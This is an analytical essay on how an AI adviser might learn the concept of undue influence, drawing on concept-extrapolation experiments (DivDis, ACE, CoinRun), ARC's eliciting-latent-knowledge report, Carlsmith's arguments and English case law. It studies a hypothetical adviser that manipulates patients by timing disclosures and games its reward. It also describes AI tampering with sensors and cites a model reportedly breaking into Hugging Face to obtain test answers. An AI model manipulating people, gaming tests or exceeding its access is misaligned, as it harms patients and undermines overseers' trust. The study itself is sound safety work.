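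Their framework usefully separates what the AI does from how the system frames options and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. If the hospital sets the wording of its questions and the adviser can't change it, the adviser loses its easiest way to rig the answers. But the hospital still has to choose the wording, and it may have a financial incentive to favour operations over tablets.

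### Questions that the adviser can't reach

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more general remedy. Suppose someone tells an AI to pursue the goal she sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The AI can't influence that goal. If she instead tells it to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. She can remove this problem by telling it to pursue the goal she would have written in the next hour if she had never switched the AI on. The AI can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what she would have written.

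For the adviser, this means following the answers that patients would have given if they had never met it. Those patients wouldn't have known that a machine could predict their decisions on different evenings, so most would have had no opinion about it. Their answers would be free of the adviser's influence but would cover only the ordinary cases, which the developer already had. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They say a process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal beforehand, including the definitions of words such as "asking" and "parent". A hospital would also have to define "patient" and "answer".

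Another option is to toss a coin to choose between the two wordings. The patient then has a 55% chance of endorsing the ban on false claims, and the adviser can't change that by choosing how to ask. If the adviser also can't influence her beforehand, the process is uninfluenceable in the formal sense, because the coin and her reactions are both facts about the environment. But for 30 or more patients in a hundred, the toss determines what undue influence means, though it is no evidence of the right meaning. It would be more honest to ask both questions, apply the rule where the answers agree, and treat the rest as cases in which patients have no settled view.

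### People who have not been influenced yet

The developer could instead describe the adviser's methods to people who have never used it and let them judge. They would know about the Thursday case but have no reason to feel grateful to the adviser. Finding such people may get harder, since influence doesn't require a conversation. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

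Fresh judges also need an accurate account of what the adviser did and why, and the adviser may be the only one who has it. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes the general problem. An AI predicts what cameras will show, and some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI's model contains the fact of the tampering, but it is difficult to train the AI to report it. The patient's contented account of her operation is rather like the camera footage. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have since used diagrams of cause and effect to define precisely what it would mean for an AI to report its beliefs honestly about things people can't see.

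Honest reports would help the judges a lot, but they wouldn't settle the meaning. Two judges who know exactly why the adviser waited can still disagree about whether it should have waited.

ARC mostly sets subtle manipulation aside, but suggests an approach to it in an appendix. In its example, a person will one day have to judge whether things have gone well, and might watch any of a great many advertisements before then. She doesn't understand how the advertisements interact with her values, so she has no strong preference in advance about which she sees. She therefore has little reason to trust the one future self who saw the advertisement an AI picked. A reader of Byrnes's argument proposed something similar for values that depend on the path a person takes. He would start from a point before the paths divide and combine the views of all the people she might become.

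This test does surprisingly well with the Thursday adviser. Suppose the patient could have heard the operation's success rate on any of seven evenings, and would have chosen the tablets after hearing it on any evening except Thursday. On Monday she has no particular wish to hear it on Thursday. The test detects that her Thursday choice is the exception, even if the adviser is completely open about why it waited.

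But good teaching can look the same. If nineteen out of twenty explanations would leave her confused about the tablets, and the adviser finds the twentieth, the well-informed version of her is also the exception. The two cases differ because with teaching she does have a preference in advance, for an explanation she can follow. So the adviser would have to ask her beforehand which kinds of difference matter to her, but her answer might depend on whether it described Thursday as "a good moment to talk" or "the evening when you are easiest to persuade".

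A related idea, from a discussion of ARC's report, is to pass judgement along one year at a time. A person in 2028 decides whether 2029 is going well before a person in 2029 judges 2030. The proposer found this a bit scary, but not really worse than the present arrangement, in which people use their own faculties to plan the next year. The comparison is fair when the influences on people are haphazard, but less reassuring if one adviser talks to every judge in the chain and can take several years to steer them toward a particular answer.

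### Asking an idealised version of the person

Some proposals use what a person would say after ideal reflection instead of their actual answers. Armstrong told AXRP that one of several approaches is to idealise human feedback in whatever way people themselves would regard as idealising it. He said that nobody yet knows which approaches are better, and he expected that some might fail immediately.

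In Carroll and colleagues' comparison, this counts as serving one privileged version of the person, so somebody has to decide which version is ideal. Derek's case shows a risk here too. If the ideal Derek would want to be a poet, an AI serving the ideal Derek could still turn the actual Derek into someone who hates poetry.

The definition is also circular when the question is about undue influence. Good reflection presumably excludes brainwashing and allows the patient to read and to talk to people who know more than she does. It might also exclude a companion who chooses what she reads first because of the conclusion that order will lead her to. To decide whether it does, the developer already needs the concept of undue influence, which the reflection was supposed to supply.

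One of Byrnes's readers doubted that there is a definite result to find. He imagined a translator guiding a bus full of strangers around Italy for a few days. Italy is large and the trip is short, so no single itinerary is the one they truly wanted. Even if the translator could read their minds, the route would depend heavily on where he took them first. Combining many routes would make the result less arbitrary, but somebody would have to choose which routes to include.

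### Whether human judgement is good enough

Another reader accepted nearly all of this and didn't find it alarming. He agreed that no sharp line separates manipulation from helpful information, because people don't have well-defined long-term goals. Drawing the line therefore takes judgement, but he thought people could do it well enough to get a future that satisfied them both in advance and afterwards, even if it wasn't the one they most wanted by some perfect standard. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful for a similar reason, since societies still vote despite proofs that no voting system can meet every reasonable requirement.

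This reply deserves more weight than formal work usually gives it. Every candidate in the adviser's table forbids the lie, and hardly any patient would endorse it, however the developer worded the question. The same is probably true of threats and of cutting a patient off from her friends. The developer can settle these cases with a few questions, and a hospital that settled only these would still prevent much of what people fear.

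The reader's standard is also harder to meet than it seems. The Thursday adviser satisfies the patient afterwards, but to satisfy her in advance, it would have to describe its plan on Monday and get her agreement. Many patients would refuse. Others might say, "Tell me when I'm in a fit state to hear it", and for them waiting would be acceptable.

How accurate people's judgments need to be depends on how the adviser uses their mistakes. Suppose patients judge nine kinds of conduct correctly and wrongly approve of a tenth. An adviser that chooses its conduct for other reasons will sometimes engage in the tenth kind by chance, but one that gains from it and can predict that patients will approve can use it in every conversation.

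## Whether trained systems find the intended meaning in new situations

An adviser that acts on a good concept of undue influence won't take advantage of patients' mistakes about it, so what trained systems learn from ordinary cases matters a great deal. Researchers have tested this mostly with pictures and simple games, where they can score the result against a known right answer.

### Smiling faces and the word "HAPPY"

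*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, a post from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, introduces a set of images called HappyFaces. Each image shows a face that is smiling or not smiling, with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, "HAPPY" is always written on the smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. A program that sorts these images perfectly may have learned to recognise either the expressions or the words. According to the post, an ordinary neural network will probably learn to recognise the words, because they are more prominent. Relying on the words would be a mistake if the programmer wanted to detect emotions, but not if she wanted to extract text.

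The program also gets unlabelled images, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images that conflict in this way. The program must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, without being told that these are the two features. It can then ask a person to label one conflicting image, and the answer shows which classifier the person wanted.

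Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting, and averaged 0.903 as that share varied from 0% to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a mostly random method can reach 0.75. For example, two copies of a perfect text reader would average 0.75, since they would be right about every word and half of the faces.

A commenter thought the task was more like sorting pictures into groups than extending a concept. A program could divide the unlabelled images into four clusters and match two of them to the labelled images. There are then two ways to pair the other two clusters with "happy" and "sad", and each gives one of the two classifiers.

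This works only if the unlabelled images contain the right four groups. Armstrong explained why on the AXRP podcast, using images of one handwritten digit above another. The labelled images show either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds, because each curve of each zero is enough to distinguish the two kinds of image. With the same labelled images, the useful way to split these features depends on the unlabelled ones. If many of those show a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they instead include digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful split is between left and right.

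Programs also tend to favour the simplest feature. Aligned AI tested this with smiling faces that had a red bar under them and frowning faces that had a blue one. A bar's colour is much easier to detect than an expression, but the company reported that its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), still separated the two features.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis, an early method of this kind. In their example, a program learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may be sorting by animal or by background, and the label on one picture of a cow in a desert would show which was intended. DivDis trains one neural network with several "heads", each giving its own answer. All the heads have to match the labels on the original pictures. On unlabelled pictures, training pushes their answers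 towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer gives no clue to another's. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well, because a head that always contradicted another would be using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that does best.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the labelled pictures, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. With four labels from the new pictures, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128.

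The push for independence can favour the wrong classifiers, though. Suppose half the HappyFaces images show a smile, half show the word "HAPPY", and the mix rate is 10%. The two correct classifiers then agree on 90% of the images, so their answers are far from independent. They share about 0.53 bits of information, which DivDis penalises. A wrong pair that disagreed on half the images would avoid the penalty. Another method, D-BAT, introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), makes its classifiers disagree as much as possible on the new data. This suits a mix rate of 100%, where the face and the word conflict in every image.

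Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version of ACE that asks for disagreement only on some of the images. For each unlabelled image x, let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second classifiers give to "happy". The chance that the first says "happy" while the second says "sad" is

p₁(x) · (1 − p₂(x)).

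If the classifiers give an image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, this is 0.42. If both give it 0.9, it is only 0.09. ACE picks out the images where the figure is highest and trains the classifiers to reduce

−log p₁(x) − log(1 − p₂(x)),

which pushes the first towards "happy" and the second towards "sad". It does the same for disagreements in the other direction, and leaves the rest of the unlabelled images alone. Small differences between the classifiers thus grow into two distinct concepts.

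The programmer has to set the minimum share of images on which ACE's classifiers should disagree. If she sets it at 10% and at least 10% of the images are conflicting, the correct classifiers can satisfy the training rule perfectly. If she sets it at 50% but only 100 of 1,000 images are conflicting, ACE requires 500 disagreements, and at least 400 of them will be on images where the face and the word match.

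Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate in six datasets. When the rate was 10%, the version of ACE that assumed a rate of at least 10% did better than any other method. The version that assumed 50% did best at rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that methods like DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to how their data are distributed.

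The programmer could try several values and keep the highest one that doesn't greatly increase the program's errors on held-out data. This was a good guide for artificial images and a moderately good one for realistic images. But Daniels and colleagues chose their cut-off using the true answers, which the programmer wouldn't have.

They also tested the methods on the original bird pictures, where a few labelled birds do appear against the wrong background. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

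| Method | Bird type, average | Background, average | Bird type, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, assuming at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |

The better version of ACE is only slightly ahead of DivDis at classifying birds but far ahead at classifying backgrounds, for which it had no labels. This is good evidence that ACE can find a second candidate meaning. It isn't evidence that ACE can tell which meaning is intended, because Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which classifier to count as the bird classifier.

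The test of ACE most relevant to an adviser is about tampering with measurements. A language model learns to predict whether an outcome is good from several measurements of it, such as sensor reports that a diamond is still in its vault. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted cases. In harder cases, something may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome, and about 10% of those cases look good but aren't. On the diamond task, ACE came within a percentage point of the best method on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real successes from fake ones. On a second task, which used stories, it was behind the best method but well ahead of the simpler ones.

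The best method looks for contradictions between measurements, which failed tampering tends to produce. ACE doesn't need these contradictions, so it might still help against a system skilful enough never to produce them. The adviser that waits until Thursday is rather like such a system, since the patient's gratitude is perfectly consistent with her account of her decision.

But in the tampering test, ACE could use the fact that nothing tampers with the measurements when the outcome is good. So whenever the two classifiers disagree, the one that classifies the outcome as bad is correct. A developer who wanted to separate patients' contentment from their freedom couldn't rely on such a rule, because some patients are steered into an operation and are content with it, while others choose freely and regret it.

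### Finding the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to an agent that has to act, whereas the programs in the picture tests only had to sort images. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fit the rewards equally well. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent received no rewards.

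| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of two possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent learned to go right. It usually got the coin only because the coin was in its way, and on one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels, compared what it saw with the training levels, and came up with both goals. A person then looked at two images, one typical of each goal, and picked the one with the coin.

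The new levels contain no rewards, so they give the agent no evidence for favouring the coin over the wall, although Fortune (2023) described it as testing which goal best explains those levels. In the paper, the person chooses between the two goals, though Armstrong and colleagues expect agents to eventually make the choice themselves. Armstrong told Fortune that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero.

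The paper's title claims to solve the problem, which seems too strong because the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those failures may be due to lava and monsters rather than a mistaken goal, but the scores don't separate the two causes.

The third row tests caution among rival meanings. Caution helped, partly because the agent starts at the far left, so going right usually brings it nearer to the coin as well. The adviser's two baselines lie in opposite directions, so moving the patient towards one moves her away from the other.

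### What changes when the concept is free choice

A developer could try ACE on undue influence. She would label the nephew's conversations as undue and the doctor's as acceptable, add many unlabelled conversations with the adviser, and train several classifiers to disagree about them.

However, unlike a smile in a picture, the adviser's reason for speaking on Thursday doesn't appear in the transcript, so she would have to include records of the adviser's forecasts and of the other evenings it considered.

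The double-digit task raises a second problem. Suppose the adviser conceals its aim in every unlabelled conversation where it forecasts accurately. Nothing in the data then leads the classifiers to separate foresight from concealment, so the developer gets a single candidate that mixes them. She can fix this by writing conversations where an adviser forecasts accurately and is open about its aim. But she has to suspect beforehand that the difference matters, and the method was supposed to help her discover such differences.

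The adviser also produces many of the unlabelled conversations. If it never discusses its timing with patients, the data will contain no cases of open timing, and the classifiers won't learn how to classify them. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent had no influence over where the game placed the coin.

ACE's training also pushes the line between "yes" and "no" into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect human concepts to have boundaries in such gaps. This is plausible for faces, because there are fewer half-smiles than smiles and straight faces. But forecasts can have any degree of accuracy, and if conversations are spread evenly along that range, there is no gap, and the boundary's position will depend on chance features of the data.

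The problem also gets harder as the number of rival meanings grows. Two classifiers can disagree in two ways, and F classifiers can disagree in 2^F − 2 ways. The four features of the human cases, plus accurate forecasting, would require five classifiers, which could disagree in 30 ways. Daniels and colleagues trained only two classifiers at a time. They also warn that classifiers can satisfy the training rule by disagreeing about something irrelevant, as long as they still match the labels. For example, the adviser's classifiers might separate long conversations from short ones.

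Even if the list is correct, somebody has to choose from it. The person in the CoinRun test knew that he wanted the coin, so one answer was enough. Patients may disagree about the Thursday case. If they do, no experiment could score the adviser's extension as correct, because scoring requires an agreed label.

The developer also cannot rely on the adviser to ask when it should. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows why with a simple classification problem in which one feature determines the label and another only correlates with it in the training data. A program that relies on the second feature can be confidently wrong when the two features point to different labels. If it asks only about cases it is unsure of, it will never ask about those. An adviser that had learned to recognise undue influence by its falsehoods would confidently classify a truthful remark timed for Thursday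 as acceptable. Training several classifiers to disagree partly addresses this, since their disagreement can reveal an ambiguity that a single classifier misses.

### Concepts learned from human writing

A real adviser would probably start with much more than a few labelled conversations, because developers build such systems on language models. These models learn words such as "pressure", "consent" and "manipulate" from a huge amount of human writing before anyone trains them to advise patients.

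Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training produces a tangle of inhuman drives that merely happen to earn high scores. In reply, Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI alignment who was then about to join Anthropic, argued that AI systems need to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in training, and that this affects what they end up wanting. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. A system that already has the concept of honesty can come to be motivated by it, and Carlsmith thinks that having it so early makes this more likely.

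He accepts that a system can know what a word means without caring about it. He also accepts that researchers who find human-like concepts inside current models may be noticing only the ones they recognise. His other evidence is that fairly basic training has given these models good habits that carry over reasonably well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the many successes as evidence that it is easy.

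This argument has some force for free choice. Human writing covers far more cases than the nephew and the doctor, including con men who read their victims perfectly and philosophers' stories about Black, Professor Plum and the goddess Diana. A language model's training data therefore contains many examples of people being accurately predicted, if only in fiction and argument. The developer may be able to learn from the model that foresight is a distinct feature and that people disagree about it, which she couldn't learn from a classifier trained on her labelled cases.

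But people have imagined these cases and still disagree about them. Carlsmith says that behaving in a human-like way amounts to applying a concept to new cases as people would. People would disagree about the Thursday case, so a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce their disagreement. Its answer might also change with the wording of the question, as people's answers do.

Carlsmith argues that an AI system's understanding may not need to be perfect. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but many are reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they learned from. He wants AI systems to be similarly reliable at following instructions and refusing to go rogue (deceive people, resist correction or seize power). Such a refusal applies to actions, and he thinks it can tolerate more error than a long-term goal that the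 system pursues as hard as it can.

The comparison works best for an adviser that isn't trying to get around its own concept of manipulation. A cat-picture classifier gains nothing by mistaking a dog for a cat, but a hospital adviser that was rewarded for operations would gain whenever its concept of manipulation left out an effective way of steering patients. Carlsmith himself raises this danger under the name "nearest unblocked strategy", in which a system takes the closest route to its goal that its constraints allow. If the constraints rule out lies and threats, the adviser is likely to turn to choosing the evening instead.

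He also says his reply doesn't solve the problem of making good behaviour carry over to new situations on the first attempt that matters. He thinks strange motives would make this harder, because people couldn't predict how those motives would apply. Relying on systems smarter than people to hold back despite such motives would, in his view, be extremely dangerous. So his argument gives more reason to expect an adviser to refuse to lie about the tablets than to expect it to handle Thursday well.

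### Recognising manipulation and avoiding it

The developer might give the adviser a written definition of what she means by manipulation. This is a little like the choice between two images in CoinRun. If the language model already has a suitable concept among several, a sentence may be enough to select it. "Don't hide your reasons for speaking" would pick out concealment as clearly as the image picked out the coin. A definition such as "don't bypass her reasoning" helps much less, because the model also has to extend "bypass" beyond ordinary cases, and people dispute whether the Thursday adviser bypasses anything.

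She might also look for the concept inside the model, commonly by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity as it processes examples with and without the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that such probes often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe trained on the nephew and the doctor could score perfectly by detecting pressure, and the developer would mistake that signal for the model's concept of undue influence.

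A model may represent manipulation correctly and still manipulate people, because later training can reward it for completing tasks regardless of what it understood before. A reader commenting on *Value generalisation 2* describes a scenario in which a model grasps human concepts fairly well and then acquires bad long-term goals while learning to succeed at tasks. The reader also cites a real case in which a model broke into the company Hugging Face, as the reader understood it, to find the answers to a test. It seems unlikely that the model did this because it misunderstood the concept of a break-in.

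The developer therefore needs to test the adviser's judgement and its conduct separately.

| | The adviser lies about the tablets | The adviser waits until Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to judge a transcript | She can compare its verdict with an agreed one | There is no agreed verdict |
| Let it advise simulated patients | She can count the lies | She can see what makes it wait |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser correctly identifies 98 of 100 lies in other advisers' transcripts. The hospital then rewards it for operations, and it lies to 6 of 100 simulated patients. It already recognizes lies well, so more training on what counts as a lie probably won't help much. The developer has to change what the adviser gains from lying or how strongly it avoids lying.

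She can also learn something about timing, although nobody can mark the adviser's opinion of the Thursday case right or wrong. Suppose the adviser postpones 40 conversations in 100 when the hospital rewards operations, but only 10 in 100 when the hospital rewards patients' understanding of their treatments. Rewarding operations has then changed when the adviser speaks to about 30 patients in 100. The hospital can decide that it doesn't want this, even if its staff still disagree about whether those patients chose freely.

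## Whether courts and regulators have kept undue influence usable

English judges have spent more than two centuries deciding which kinds of influence to reject, without first settling what makes a choice free. Franklin and colleagues observe in their primer on concept extrapolation that a significant part of the legal work of parliaments is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. Courts do something similar when they decide whether an old rule covers a new kind of case. The primer doesn't discuss undue influence, and the judges weren't thinking about machines, so reading the cases as a record of concept extrapolation goes beyond both the primer and the judgments.

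### Miss Allcard and the sisterhood

In 1871 a rich merchant's daughter named Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood devoted to charity. She took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave nearly all her property to the head of the order, Miss Skinner. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get the property back. The Spectator reported in February 1887, after the first trial, that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

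The case reached the Court of Appeal later that year as *Allcard v Skinner*. The order's rules required a sister to obey her superior as the voice of God and forbade her to consult outsiders without permission. The judges held that a person with so much influence who receives so large a gift must show that the giver acted freely, which Miss Skinner could not do. A majority still rejected the claim because Miss Allcard had waited too long to make it.

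Later courts have relied on Lord Justice Lindley's test. The recipient does not have to justify a small gift, but must justify one too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives.

### How the courts avoid defining a free will

The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her home as security for her husband's or his company's debts and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and he thought it impossible to be more precise.

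That sentence gives a judge almost nothing to work with. The courts manage because they mostly decide cases by asking other questions.

Someone who complains of overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, has to prove it. Lawyers call this actual undue influence. Abuse of a relationship of trust is much harder to prove, since the person accused may never have said or done anything a witness could describe. For these cases the courts developed presumed undue influence. The complainant has to show that she trusted the other party or was under his sway, and that the transaction calls for an explanation. If she shows both, he will normally lose unless he produces evidence that he didn't abuse his position.

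For some relationships, including parent and child, solicitor and client, and medical adviser and patient, the court presumes influence and hears no argument against it. It doesn't presume that anyone misused that influence. If it did, Lord Nicholls explained, the law would presume that undue influence produced every child's birthday present to a parent, and every patient's agreement to pay her doctor's reasonable fees, until someone proved otherwise.

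| Transaction | Does one party have influence? | Does it call for explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient agrees to pay her doctor's reasonable fee | Yes, the court presumes it | No |
| Miss Allcard gives away nearly all her property | Yes | Yes |
| A wife guarantees her husband's business debts | Often, but she has to prove it | Not ordinarily |
| A patient has the operation after the adviser waits until Thursday | Yes, if the adviser counts as a medical adviser | No |

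The last row is an analogy, not a statement of English law. The doctrine deals with gifts and contracts, and none of these judges considered a choice between two treatments.

Judges disagree about how far undue influence depends on wrongdoing. Lord Nicholls held that it means misused influence. But Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a 2004 appeal that the recipient of a gift lost even though, as she pointed out, nobody had accused her of doing anything wrong. The court intervened on public policy grounds, to keep the influence in such a relationship from disadvantaging the giver when ordinary motives can't explain the gift. On that view, a court could find undue influence by an AI adviser without asking whether the adviser has intentions, a question that must be answered under several philosophical accounts of manipulation.

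### Returning to the words of 1887

The House of Lords also had to correct an earlier extension of the concept. In 1985 Lord Scarman had called Lindley's requirement "manifest disadvantage". The label suited a gift, or a sale at too low a price. It worked badly when wives began guaranteeing their husbands' overdrafts, because judges could read it in two ways. On a narrow reading, the guarantee is plainly to the wife's disadvantage, since she takes on a serious debt and gets nothing personally. On a wider reading, it may well benefit her, because the business supports the family.

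Lord Nicholls rejected both readings. He discarded the label and went back to Lindley's question of whether ordinary motives could account for the transaction, which they usually can when a wife gives a guarantee.

This is very close to what Armstrong recommends. A label that had summarised the old cases well enough took on two meanings when a new kind of case arose, and the court compared the new case with the original reasoning instead of the latest summary. It could do so because Lindley had written down his reasons. If the law reports had recorded only that Miss Allcard's gift was suspect and a birthday present wasn't, Lord Nicholls would have had little reasoning to consult.

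The courts have also extended the concept. The rules that protect wives from their husbands' creditors now cover husbands and unmarried couples, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal applied them to a junior employee who had guaranteed her employer's overdraft. Under *Etridge*, a bank has to take precautions when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, but ordinarily not when it lends to the couple jointly. In June 2025 the Supreme Court dealt with loans that combine the two, deciding in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* that the bank must take precautions if more than a trivial part of a joint loan goes to pay one partner's own debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) adds the decision to an account of the leading cases.

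### A checklist for banks

Banks need to know before they lend whether a guarantee will be enforceable, and they can't see what happens between a husband and wife. Lord Nicholls therefore gave them a procedure to follow instead of asking them to find out whether the wife was acting freely. The bank must write to her directly, ask her to name a solicitor, send that solicitor the financial details, and wait for written confirmation that he has advised her. The solicitor must meet her without her husband present, explain in plain language that she could lose her home, tell her that the decision is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead.

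The Court of Appeal would have gone further and required the solicitor to satisfy himself that the wife was free of improper influence, and to refuse to act if he wasn't satisfied. The House of Lords thought that this inquiry would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive, and that many wives would be outraged by the questions. Lord Nicholls accepted that his procedure wouldn't protect every wife.

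The law applies a vague standard after the event and a precise checklist before it, and the checklist does not include free will. A developer could divide her problem in the same way. Her AI adviser would have to follow a set procedure even when it could argue for an exception, and people would examine the hard cases later. But much of the legal checklist's value depends on the solicitor.

### Independent advice against a better forecaster

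Judges have never treated independent advice as proof that a gift was made freely. Lord Nicholls noted that someone may fully understand a gift and still be acting under another person's influence. Law Journals' *Hart & anr v Burbidge & ors* records a 2013 ruling that independent advice is neither essential to prove that a giver acted freely nor always enough. *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a report of the 2004 appeal, records a stricter requirement that the advice be "relevant and effective" in freeing the giver from the influence.

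A solicitor can meet this condition when the influence comes from a husband, because he knows more law than the husband, sees the wife alone, and gives advice the husband can only guess at. These advantages don't help much against the hospital's adviser, which can predict what an independent surgeon will say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser's selected facts have raised a patient's chance of choosing the operation to 80%, and that an hour with the surgeon would normally bring it back to 60%. The adviser truthfully mentions the surgeon's main worry in passing beforehand, so she is already used to it when he raises it, and her chance falls only to 75%. She has seen an honest expert in private, and the file shows that the hospital followed the procedure. By the 2004 standard the advice wasn't effective, but neither she nor the surgeon could know that.

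The hospital could have her consult a second AI system as capable as the first, but this would help only if the second system had a different objective. *Etridge* allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, partly to save money, because the solicitor owed her a separate professional duty when advising her. Two systems trained to increase the number of operations have no such duty, so consulting both would not protect a patient any better than consulting one.

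The relationship test still applies, since a more capable adviser has more influence. But it gives the same result whether the adviser stays silent, gives a balanced account, presents selected facts or lies.

Lindley's question holds up better. It concerns what happened rather than how, so it doesn't matter how well anyone forecast the result. If an adviser talked a patient into leaving her house to the company that built the adviser, the gift would need explaining however subtle the conversation had been. The test misses the Thursday case because people have hip operations for ordinary reasons.

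A hospital could extend the test to patterns across thousands of patients, which these courts had no occasion to consider because a judge sees only one transaction. One patient's operation needs no explanation. But if 80 in 100 patients choose surgery after talking to the adviser, and only 55 in 100 similar patients choose it after a balanced account, the difference needs explaining. The hospital could then put the burden on the developer, as a court puts it on the recipient of a large gift. She would have to answer with training records and experiments, and a persuasive explanation from the adviser itself would count for very little.

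### Cases that never reach a court

Miss Allcard sued because she had left the order and changed her mind. If she had stayed, she would presumably have continued to think the gift was right, and there would have been no case. The law of undue influence developed largely from complaints by people who came to regret a transaction, or by others on their behalf. A patient who is grateful for her operation doesn't complain. The most skilful influence is therefore the least likely to appear in the precedents or in a survey of patients.

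Courts also act after the event. They can order someone to return a gift or release a wife from a guarantee, but they can't undo a patient's hip replacement. And the people they judge have roughly equal abilities. A judge can usually imagine how a father dominated his children, and Lord Nicholls could rely on his sense of what to expect from a reasonable husband. Nobody has a comparable sense of what to expect from a reasonable AI system that can compare a thousand sentences before choosing one.

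### Whether the concept adds anything in medical research

Research ethics has its own concept of undue influence, which one critic thinks adds nothing. The *Belmont Report* of 1979, which set out principles for American research on human subjects, says that undue influence occurs through an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture" made to obtain compliance. It adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. Each adjective in the definition expresses a judgement, so a committee has to know which rewards are improper before it can apply the definition.

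In *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that ethics committees could stop worrying about undue inducement. He divided it into four parts: a person is offered something desirable, the offer is so attractive that it is hard to resist, it leads her to judge badly, and her bad judgment exposes her to a serious risk of harm. A committee has to reject any study with unreasonable risks before anyone is offered money to join, so the fourth part is missing from an approved study. People may then join for the money, as they take jobs for the money, without being unduly induced.

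Emanuel's argument implies that a ban on undue inducement prohibits nothing once the committee has removed the dangerous studies. He accepts that this depends on good review, but it also depends on the participant being the kind of person the committee had in mind. A study that is safe for most people may be dangerous for a man with a weak heart, and a large payment gives him a reason not to mention it. Bentley and Thacker (2004) asked American pharmacy students about hypothetical drug trials. Higher pay didn't seem to blind them to the risks, but it had some effect on how willing they were to hide activities the trial prohibited.

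Ruth Grant and Jeremy Sugarman, also writing in 2004, thought that an incentive could be wrong for reasons other than physical risk. One of their examples is a person with a principled objection to a study who agrees to take part only because the payment is large. They are troubled that somebody has paid her to set her principles aside, even if no harm follows.

The hospital's two treatments are like approved studies, because a doctor could properly recommend either. If influence is undue only when it leads to serious harm, the adviser is free to steer patients toward either treatment. Many patients would still object, for reasons closer to Grant and Sugarman's.

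### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act ties manipulation to harm in the same way. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies if four conditions are all met. Somebody must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

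The Act doesn't define the techniques. The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025, but they are not binding, and the final interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to. No human has to intend this. A system may have picked up the technique from its training data, or learned during training that it earns approval. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider has a defence as long as it took suitable precautions.

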